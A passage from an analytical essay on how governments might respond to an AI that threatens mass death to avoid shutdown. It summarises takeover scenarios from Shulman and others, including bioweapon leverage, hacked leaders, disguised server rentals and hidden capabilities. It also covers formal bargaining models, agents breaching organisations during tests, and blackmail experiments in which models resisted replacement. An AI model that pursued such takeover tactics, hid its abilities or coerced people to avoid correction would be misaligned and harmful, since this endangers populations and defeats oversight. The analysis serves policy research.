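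Sotala also explained why an AI might act before it was sure of winning. If several developers are building powerful systems, each AI may expect a rival to overtake it, and may prefer a small chance of winning now to a smaller one later. Some AIs may seek only enough autonomy to protect themselves from stronger ones, rather than control of the world. In a scenario he called "the wars of the desperate AIs", escaped systems do catastrophic damage before humans contain them. But his scenarios mostly involve attacks rather than demands, and the ability to kill ten million people does not by itself enable an AI to make the survivors comply.

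### Shulman's scenario

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman, who studies the long-term risks of AI, described how an AI might get such a hold. He assumed that AIs with goals of their own had already taken over the computers they ran on, so the software for monitoring and correcting them no longer worked. In his view, such AIs would usually do best to wait while people, with their help, went on building robots and automated armies, until the army stopped taking orders. Threats would become useful if the AIs had to move sooner, because they feared discovery or expected newer models to replace them.

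At that stage the AIs would have great skill but control few machines. Shulman thought biological weapons would suit them best, and that an AI able to kill most of humanity would be on the level of the nuclear superpowers.

The AI would at first demand only that nobody interfere while it built robots and factories that could survive without people. Governments might otherwise destroy its data centres once they learned that it was misbehaving. Shulman asked whether they would still do so after the AI had shown that it could kill the overwhelming majority of their citizens.

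Refusing would mean death now, while complying would mean a loss that might come later or not at all. A government that complied could hope to catch up with the AI in the meantime. The AI would promise to treat people well, and although nobody could check whether it meant it, the promise might be true.

The AI could also show people that surrender worked. If it released a disease and controlled the remedy, those who gave in would live while the others died. Shulman thought many people might then surrender themselves or their states.

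An AI could also threaten individual leaders. If it had broken into enough phones and computers, it would often know where a president was, and it might use stolen money to hire people to kill him. Countries that lagged behind in AI would instead get offers, such as technology in return for land, workers and data centres, with a warning that someone else would accept if they declined. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, though he could imagine an AI getting round this by pretending to be a criminal gang that wanted to rent servers.

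Shulman compared this with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztec empire were local people allied with a small, better-armed force. The Spanish later subjugated their allies as well. He did not think any one method was guaranteed to work, and said that the threat of mass death alone "isn't enough to takeover everything" but would hold off many measures governments might otherwise take.

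### Would a government rather lose most of its people?

Patel objected that governments would foresee what would follow the first demand, and that if the AI aimed to take over, they would rather lose most of their population than lose power completely. Shulman replied that the choice would be between "certain death now" and an uncertain future in which people might still compete.

The first section's inequality shows where they disagree. Suppose an AI threatens to kill 40 million people in a country of 50 million, and the government puts the chance that it would do so after a refusal, *p*, at 0.9. If the government puts the chance that the AI will kill them even after it complies, *q*, at 0.5, complying saves 16 million lives on average. If it puts *q* at 0.85, complying saves only 2 million. Patel's government refuses because it expects later demands to take everything it has, which makes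 *F* enormous. Shulman's government complies because it is unsure about both *q* and *F*, and the deaths after a refusal are the only part it can estimate with confidence.

The record gives Patel only partial support. Most Ukrainians rejected a Russian-controlled government regardless of how many deaths were expected, but that experiment never described deaths on this scale. No government in the record has knowingly chosen the deaths of most of its people over the loss of power. Denmark's government accepted occupation in 1940, when the alternative was a hopeless fight, in return for promises it had little reason to believe. Officials and citizens would also have different things to lose. A cabinet in a bunker might survive an attack that killed most voters, and a dictator might care more about his office than about his people's lives.

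Shulman's case depends on the words "certain" and "now". Until the AI has its own factories, it needs people to run power stations and make chips, so killing most of them might destroy it. Shulman argued that this risk would deter an AI less than it would deter a human government, because an AI may not mind losing individual copies of itself. But he accepted that some copies would have to survive with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy, which would take either a very large stock of machinery or technology that does not yet exist. The threat is therefore least believable at the start, when the AI most needs governments to leave it alone. An AI that expected to be switched off whatever it did might carry out the threat anyway, and officials could not easily tell whether they were facing such an AI.

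Complying to gain time also helps a government only if it can use the time better than its opponent. Israel used the days it gained over Entebbe to prepare a rescue, but an AI would use the time to build the factories it had demanded permission to build. A government might still benefit if it could move people to safety, develop a treatment or find the source of the threat before the AI stopped needing humans.

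The offers to individual leaders and lagging states are more plausible than Patel allowed, because secret payments have undermined joint refusals before. France, for example, reportedly paid a ransom a year after the G8 pledge. Killing leaders has a poorer record of forcing countries to give in, and Iran went on fighting after Khamenei's death. A threat might work better if the leader kept it secret, since his colleagues could not replace him for giving in.

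### Goldstein's bargaining model

Goldstein also expects conflict between AIs and governments but does not assume that the governments yield. He starts from a standard model in which two sides can either divide a stock of resources worth 1 or fight for all of it, but fighting destroys part. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the stock, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, to each. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 leaves both better off than war, so something else must explain why they would fight.

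One reason the AI and humans might fail to reach a deal is that they disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80 percent chance and humans think they have 70 percent. The AI will want at least 0.64 of what is at stake and humans at least 0.56, which adds up to 1.2, more than the whole. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with AI. Developers measure AI systems with tests whose scores do not convert into a chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought such a war before, and the systems' reasoning is hard to inspect. Many people also assume that AI will always be a docile tool, so officials might not realize there was anything to bargain about.

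A believable threat of mass death makes disagreement about who would win matter less. If both sides agreed that a war would destroy nine tenths of everything, the same overconfident parties would expect to get only 0.08 and 0.07 from fighting, and both would prefer almost any division to war. Officials would still refuse if they doubted that the AI could do such damage, and might surrender to a bluff if they overestimated what it could do.

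The second reason for war is that neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain when the balance of power is changing. A government that expects an AI to grow much stronger knows that today's terms will not last, so it may attack while it still can. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 for this reason. The AI, expecting an attack, may strike first. A series of short deals could still prevent war if power shifted gradually, but Goldstein points out that AI systems might gain new abilities suddenly.

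Some bargains change the balance of power. An AI would become weaker by accepting an off-switch and stronger by getting permission to improve itself, so Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either. Shulman's small demand has the same problem, because the factories an AI built during the truce would help it enforce its next demand. This gives a government a reason to refuse early, when fighting might still succeed, but not once it thinks it has already lost.

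Goldstein's third reason is that a war with an AI may be harder to limit. Human enemies often limit their wars by stopping at a river or a border, or by sparing cities and avoiding nuclear weapons, and each side expects the other to recognise the same limit. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, so it will hold back only if it expects the other to. An AI may have no civilians or territory to match a human city, and its data centres may stand inside cities. Governments would have less reason to expect restraint after a refusal, which might frighten them into complying. They would also have less reason to believe that the AI would stop at its first demand. Goldstein suggests creating limits artificially, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica or by publishing a list that matches each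 human city with a cluster of computers.

His model predicts difficulty in reaching any lasting agreement, which could lead to war as easily as to surrender. It also treats each side as a single rational decision-maker, so it leaves out the frightened relatives, divided cabinets and secret payments that decided many of the hostage cases.

### Three formal models from 2026

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculated when an AI would do better to seize control than to cooperate. In his model the AI earns one unit of reward in each period until humans shut it down. Seizing control has a one-time cost and permanently ends the risk of shutdown. If the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per period and the AI values each period's reward at 99 percent of the previous one's, cooperating is worth about 50 units and seizing control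 is worth 99 units minus its cost. The AI therefore seizes control if the cost is below about 49. If the chance of shutdown is 10 percent and the AI values each period's reward at 90 percent of the previous one's, it seizes control only if the cost is below about 3.7.

Saklakov then let the humans in his model respond. He concluded that if the AI loses nothing by fighting, no stable peace is possible, because rational humans will try to shut it down first. The humans never consider giving in, and the AI never makes a threat, since he assumed that any attempt to seize control succeeds. In the model, a policy of early shutdown is still dangerous, because a greater chance of shutdown makes confrontation more attractive to the AI.

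The economist Henry Thompson reached a more hopeful result in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The paper considers a far stronger AI that cares nothing for people and decides whether to trade with them or rob them. It will trade if humans can punish theft. If they cannot, it will still take less when people can move to territory that a rival AI controls, or when it is patient enough to want their output for years to come. Even without these protections, people can threaten to produce only what they need to survive. Because the AI cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, it has to pay for them in advance. Thompson borrowed this idea from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. He found that the worst outcome requires an AI that has little interest in the future and that humans can neither punish nor escape.

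The people Thompson describes can make their own threat by refusing to work. By the same logic, an AI that wanted their output would lose it by killing them, so they would have some reason to doubt that it would carry out its threat. This protection lasts only until the AI can make the goods more cheaply itself. Shulman's AI demands time to build factories so that it can stop depending on people.

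The philosopher Aydin Mohseni built a model around this dependence in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026). In the model, bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, so an AI that can make failure terrible for humans can reach a peaceful agreement that both sides accept but that leaves humans worse off than before AI existed. This is the nearest formal equivalent of Shulman's scenario, although Mohseni does not describe an ultimatum.

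In Mohseni's model, humans have two kinds of leverage over an AI that does not care about them, because their cooperation adds to its output and they could damage it. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need a quarter of all resources to live as well as before. If their cooperation adds 20 percent to the AI's total output, it will never willingly give them more than 20 percent of the resources. If they could also destroy a tenth of its output, the two kinds of leverage add up to 30 percent and a deal at 25 percent becomes possible. Once robots reduce the value of human cooperation to 5 percent, the total falls to 15 percent and no such deal exists.

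| | Saklakov | Thompson | Mohseni |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's choice | Seize control or cooperate | Rob people or trade with them | What share of resources to accept |
| What humans can do | Shut it down first | Punish it, leave, or produce less | Withhold cooperation, damage it, or halt its development |
| When humans are safe | Fighting would make the AI worse off | They can punish it or leave, or it is patient | They have enough leverage, or it cares enough about them |

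Their predictions differ largely because they make different assumptions about how much the AI needs people. Saklakov's AI needs nothing from humans except that they not switch it off. Thompson's AI wants what people produce, and Mohseni's needs people less over time. None of them has been able to compare a model with an actual case.

Mohseni also found that humans might halt the development of a more capable AI even when continuing could benefit both sides, because the AI could not bind its stronger future self to a promise. An AI that expected this would hide its abilities, whether or not it meant any harm. But an AI that hid its abilities would find it hard to threaten anyone, since a threat works only if the target knows what the threatener can do. Like the uranium thief of 1979, who gave investigators a sample to prove his threat, an AI that demonstrated its power would also give its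 developers a reason to search for it.

### What AI systems had done by 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had broken into real organisations without permission, but there was no public record of an AI making a demand backed by mass harm. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test of their hacking skills that was supposed to be isolated. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. Anthropic wrote in June that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged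 that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Models have made smaller threats in experiments. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of sixteen models from several developers. In one test, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately closed off most other ways for the model to save itself and put the evidence of the affair where the model would find it. In another version, Claude had to say whether it thought the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test.

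The model made the same modest demand as the AI in Shulman's scenario, that people not switch it off, but it threatened only to embarrass one man. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Because the executive was fictional, the experiment measured how often a model would make the threat, not how often a person would give in to it.

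## 2026: Applying the record to an AI, and what a refusal rule would need

No government has had to answer an ultimatum from an AI. An AI differs from bombers, kidnappers and nuclear states in several ways, some of which would make a government more likely to yield and others more likely to refuse.

### How an AI's threat would differ

Bombs killed about one Londoner in 300 during the Second World War, and the largest sieges endangered about 2,000 people. In Shulman's scenario the AI can kill most of a population. *H* would be far larger, and ministers would know that their own families might die, both of which favour yielding. It is unclear how large a loss governments will accept. Britain's decision to declare war in 1939 may be the best guide, because its planners had assumed that bombing could kill 600,000 people in sixty days, about one in 80 of the population. But ministers could hope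 that the bombers would not come, and most people would have survived even if the forecast had been right.

A demand to leave some servers running sounds trivial, which also makes yielding more likely. West Germany, Japan and India each regretted freeing prisoners and became firmer afterwards, but a government that gave an AI time to build its own factories might have no second chance to refuse. Denmark's ministers accepted occupation in 1940 and resigned over new German demands in 1943, when German troops already held the country. A cabinet that saw this risk would have a strong reason to refuse at once.

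Officials could not check whether an AI would keep its promises, which favours refusing. AI systems might eventually offer better proof than people can. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) lists interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's internal workings, among the things that could make an AI's commitments verifiable. The paper is about bargains between AI systems, though, and humans might not understand or trust the proof. The same tools could also make an AI's threat more believable.

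Nuclear threats between states often failed because the state making them would have suffered for using the weapon. An AI has no cities to bomb and no citizens to impoverish, so its threat would be more credible. It needs computers and electricity, but if its copies were running inside the target's own banks and hospitals, the government would have to damage its own economy to attack the copies. Leaders would also find it harder to rally the public without an enemy to strike.

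City bombing hit people whatever they thought of their government, so a Londoner could not save himself by surrendering. Shulman's AI would control the remedy for its own disease, so it could spare people, companies or countries one at a time. Private targets have often paid when governments refused, as companies did in Argentina in the 1970s. The AI's ability to spare targets separately probably favours yielding more than any other difference from bombing, because a government might no longer be able to refuse on everyone's behalf.

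Threatening leaders personally might or might not make them give in. Haiti's rulers gave up power in 1994 in return for an amnesty, yet Iran kept fighting after Khamenei's death. An AI that could read officials' messages would know whom to approach in secret.

Short deadlines favour yielding unless officials have already prepared to refuse. Hácha had a few hours and the Danish cabinet about two. Neither had a workable defence, and both yielded. Spain's government had 48 hours to save Miguel Ángel Blanco and refused, in line with its settled policy towards ETA. A minister could surrender to an AI with a phone call, but shutting down one that has spread to many computers could take months.

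Doubt about whether a threat is real is a reason to refuse, or at least to wait. Nobody who sent the American government an anonymous nuclear threat in the 1970s had a bomb, and officials learned to check such threats before treating them as serious. A person might claim to be an AI to seem more dangerous, and an AI might pose as a criminal gang. The AI could remove the doubt by killing some people first, though Abrahms's findings suggest that this would make the survivors less willing to concede.

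### Two demands in numbers

Suppose an AI threatens a country of 50 million people (all figures here are invented). Officials think there is a 40 percent chance that it will kill 10 million people if the country refuses (*p* = 0.4) and a 10 percent chance that it will do so even if the country complies (*q* = 0.1). Complying would save 3 million lives on average, or (0.4 − 0.1) × 10 million. The officials consider permanently losing control of their country as bad as 20 million deaths.

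The AI's first demand is "do not shut these servers down for a month." Leaving them on for a month does almost no harm in itself, so *C* is close to zero. But officials think there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI will use the month to take control when it would otherwise have failed, so *F* is 0.1 × 20 million, or 2 million. They give in. If the AI instead demands that they hand over control, *C* is 20 million straight away, and they refuse.

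| What officials believe | Lives saved by complying | Leave the servers on | Hand over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimates above | 3 million | Costs 2 million: give in | Costs 20 million: refuse |
| The threat is probably a bluff (*p* = 0.2) | 1 million | Costs 2 million: refuse | Costs 20 million: refuse |
| The AI may well kill anyway (*q* = 0.3) | 1 million | Costs 2 million: refuse | Costs 20 million: refuse |
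| The month is twice as dangerous | 3 million | Costs 4 million: refuse | Costs 20 million: refuse |
| 40 million people would die | 12 million | Costs 2 million: give in | Costs 20 million: refuse |
| 40 million would die, and the threat is almost certainly real (*p* = 0.9) | 32 million | Costs 2 million: give in | Costs 20 million: give in |
| The AI has a nine-in-ten chance of taking control anyway | 3 million | Costs 0.2 million: give in | Costs 2 million: give in |

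The decision about the servers is close. Officials would refuse if *p* fell below 0.3, if *q* rose above 0.2, or if the chance that the month proved decisive rose above 15 percent. Nobody could estimate any of these numbers that precisely. Specialists could judge a nuclear extortion note partly by checking whether any uranium was missing, but they could not tell from an inventory whether an AI had designed a disease.

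The decision about control is much less sensitive. Even if the threat were certain and the AI sure to keep its promise, complying would save 10 million lives, half of what officials think they would lose by giving up control. They would comply only if the AI threatened far more people and the threat was likely to be real, or if they expected to lose control anyway. With 40 million lives at stake, for example, *p* would have to exceed 0.6. In the last row they are in Hácha's position, giving up little that they expected to keep. An AI might therefore gain more by convincing officials that they would lose control anyway than by threatening more deaths.

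The figure of 20 million is the hardest to defend, but replacing it with the 12 million deaths extrapolated from the Ukrainian experiment would not change either answer in the first row.

The AI might ask for another month when the first one ended. Each request would pass the same test, but if the government runs a one-in-ten risk of losing control every month, it has only a 28 percent chance of still being in control after a year. A cabinet that foresaw a year of extensions would put *F* above 14 million and refuse the first request. One month might still be worth granting if officials could use it to reduce the number of people the AI could kill, by distributing a treatment or moving people to safety. If they halved that number, complying with the next demand would save only 1.5 million lives, and they would refuse.

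### What officials did in exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran over two months, starting in the spring of 2025. In each, players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts.

In the first round, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, spread around the world, and begun taking over factories.

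The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter a move against Taiwan. If an AI had attacked, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They thought the United States could not do both, so they wanted to know quickly who was responsible.

Players in all four exercises wanted to attack it once they knew it was an AI, but they did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do so without their manufacturers. In two exercises they worried about public panic, and they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

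The AI in the scenario never communicated and had no known aims, so the players had nothing to concede. They wanted to understand its motives so that they could communicate with it. Their first impulse was to fight, but they were responding to 26 deaths, which is very different from a threat to kill millions. According to Rich Girven, who works on the programme, RAND has run 52 exercises using nine AI scenarios. He says the exercises are meant to prepare officials rather than to predict what officials will do.

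Refusing may also fail because the government acts too slowly. The online essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington, based on the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI experts and former officials took part. When the AI rebelled openly, the players unplugged all the servers in every country, but this took a few months. By then a much more capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. That judgment depends on what they assumed such an AI could do, but any government would face the practical problem of delay.

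Real officials have acted faster when dealing with a company they could contact directly. In June 2026, the American government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Amazon had warned officials about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The models were not threatening anyone, so the government risked little by giving the order.

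### How the public might react

Companies expect an AI disaster to turn people against them. *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, a Digital Trends summary of an October 2026 Axios report, says leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been working through scenarios for a public and political revolt. Several industry insiders expected a major incident within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, electricity or water. OpenAI said it did not consider its scenarios inevitable. In Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a warning that AI agents could take over the internet "far-fetched."

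Much of the planning is about how to brief Congress before angry voters demand new laws. The companies want to influence those laws, so they have a reason to take a backlash seriously. Proposals already include a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a mandatory kill switch for advanced systems. The kill switch has support from both parties, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI.

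A June 2026 survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 63 percent of Americans would rather ban AI outright than leave it unregulated, according to Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'*. Nearly 80 percent preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. People who chose a ban might have chosen a milder option if offered one. No pollster seems to have asked whether people would still support a shutdown if an AI threatened to kill millions in response.

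Their anger could also support either answer. Voters who blamed AI companies for the danger might insist on a shutdown, or they might punish the companies later and want ministers to do whatever would keep people alive. A shutdown would also hurt them even if the AI did nothing. Digital Trends points out that AI is now so embedded in the economy that serious restrictions could disrupt it. Leaving the servers on would avoid that disruption, which could make *C* negative for the first demand, as it perhaps was when Spain withdrew from a war most Spaniards opposed.

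### What a refusal rule could still achieve

The usual argument for a no-concessions policy is that it discourages the next kidnapper. If only one AI can threaten mass death, and it does so once, a government has no other threateners to deter by building a reputation for firmness, so *F* consists entirely of that AI's own later demands.

The policy might still deter the AI from making the threat, but in Lapan and Sandler's model it can do so only if the AI believes the policy and has something to lose. The developer of an AI facing deletion could give it something to lose by promising to store it instead, although the AI would have to believe that promise too.

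Even in a single crisis, being predictably stubborn can help. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI called Alice demands everything if she can prove that the other side would eventually accept, and otherwise accepts half. A government would face a smaller demand from such an AI if it were certain not to break its own rule. Officials cannot prove how they will behave, but an AI that had studied their past decisions might predict it fairly well. That could hurt them if they had a record of announcing firm policies and then breaking them.

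Refusing regains much of its usual benefit if many AI systems could make such threats. Developers train models on text that includes news reports, so later models would probably learn how a government had responded to earlier threats. Copies of the same model might also reason alike, so one copy's success would give the others reason to expect the same. If giving in once led to four more threats, each doing harm equivalent to 500,000 deaths, *F* would rise by 2 million. In the example above, leaving the servers on would then do harm equivalent to 4 million deaths and save only 3 million lives, so officials would refuse.

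This is a guess about how AI systems would respond. DiGiovanni's model leaves out reputation because it has only two parties. Some systems might also want nothing a government could give, so a rule about concessions would not affect them.

### What the rule would have to settle

The decision might have to be made within an hour or two. A law could let one official order a shutdown but require several people to agree to any concession, so that frightening one leader would not be enough to win one. Excluding anyone the AI had threatened personally would let it remove the firmest minister from the decision by threatening him. Written instructions given in advance would avoid this problem. Helmut Schmidt and his wife, for example, put on record that the government should not exchange prisoners for them.

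The rule would also have to bind companies, because they own most of the servers. Otherwise an AI could make its demand to a chief executive, as the criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline did, and the government could say that it had conceded nothing. Other countries would have to refuse too, because American refusal would achieve little if the AI could move to servers in a country that had accepted its terms. France reportedly paid a ransom after the G8 pledge, which suggests that a joint declaration without penalties probably would not be enough.

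The rule would also have to define a concession. If every delay counts as one, officials cannot stall, as Israel did over Entebbe, while they check whether the threat is real or prepare a response. If no delay counts, the AI can gain a year by asking for one month at a time. The rule could allow a single delay of fixed length, during which the AI gets no new computers, money or legal powers. Talking could remain legal, as it is under the American directive on hostages. DiGiovanni notes that a party can protect itself from pressure by refusing to learn what the other has committed to, but he calls this risky. Against a threat of mass death it would be reckless, because the AI might carry out a threat that officials had declined to hear.

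The policy has to be public, since an AI cannot take account of a rule it does not know about. Plans for finding and switching off the AI's copies would have to stay secret, preferably on paper and away from any network it might read. But secrecy about concessions during the Iran affair kept American voters from learning what the kidnappers already knew. Officials would find it harder to hide a concession if they had to report it to legislators within days, though legislators might leak the news during the crisis.

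An AI can wait for a new leader, who might not keep a predecessor's promise to refuse. Nixon's remark about blackmail became a policy that outlasted him, but Reagan broke it in secret. Germany refused to exchange prisoners for Schleyer in 1977 but released a murderer in an exchange in 2024. Israel never adopted the Shamgar committee's limits on prisoner exchanges. A statute would be harder to reverse than a speech, especially with the kind of penalty that Sandler and Arce suggested. But a law that no successor could change would also stop officials from giving in when refusing would be a terrible mistake. The German constitutional court's objection to binding the state in advance is stronger when an AI threatens to kill most of a population.

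Even a carefully written rule would not hold if refusing meant disaster. Companies became less willing to pay ransomware criminals partly because they had better backups. Players in RAND's exercises wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, along with secure communications and a tested way to shut down particular machines. In the server example, officials would refuse even without a rule if preparations halved the deaths.

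### When language models answer threats

Officials might ask an AI how to respond, or let one bargain for them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

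Eight of the options were concessions, some of them minor, but no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest option they used was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the models may have been responding to the story as well as the time limit. The models also played against each other, in games that one side won. Still, a model that behaved this way as an adviser might recommend refusal to a cabinet that had already lost.

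*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early tests some models never yielded to threats, while others, including strong models, often yielded to pointless ones, such as "suspend your campaign or I'll spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas." The researchers had to rewrite the models' instructions to get varied and sensible answers. A government that delegated its bargaining to a model could therefore find that it never yields or yields too easily, depending on the model and a few lines of instructions.

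They were testing a way to make failed bargaining less harmful. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a shopkeeper unless he leaves the market. The shopkeeper gives the AI agent that bargains for him a surrogate goal, which is to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out that threat, the shopkeeper loses nothing.

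The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. Each contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and the researchers checked whether models answered both in the same way. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it further on examples came much closer to producing matching answers, and so did splitting the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model first decided whether it faced a threat to burn money, then rewrote that threat as the ordinary one, and then answered the rewritten version with no mention of surrogate goals. The three-step method also changed the model's behaviour least in other situations.

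The tests used older models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and let them only give in or refuse. Real threats have no obvious harmless equivalent, and the threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the harmless act.

To use the idea against an AI that threatened mass death, a government's negotiator would have to treat some harmless loss, such as the AI destroying its own computers, as if it were as bad as millions of deaths. The AI could then threaten that loss instead, and nobody would die if the talks failed. But the negotiator would give in just as often as before, and could surrender control of a country to save the AI's computers. Voters would be very unlikely to let ministers honour such a deal, and an AI that foresaw this would go back to threatening people.
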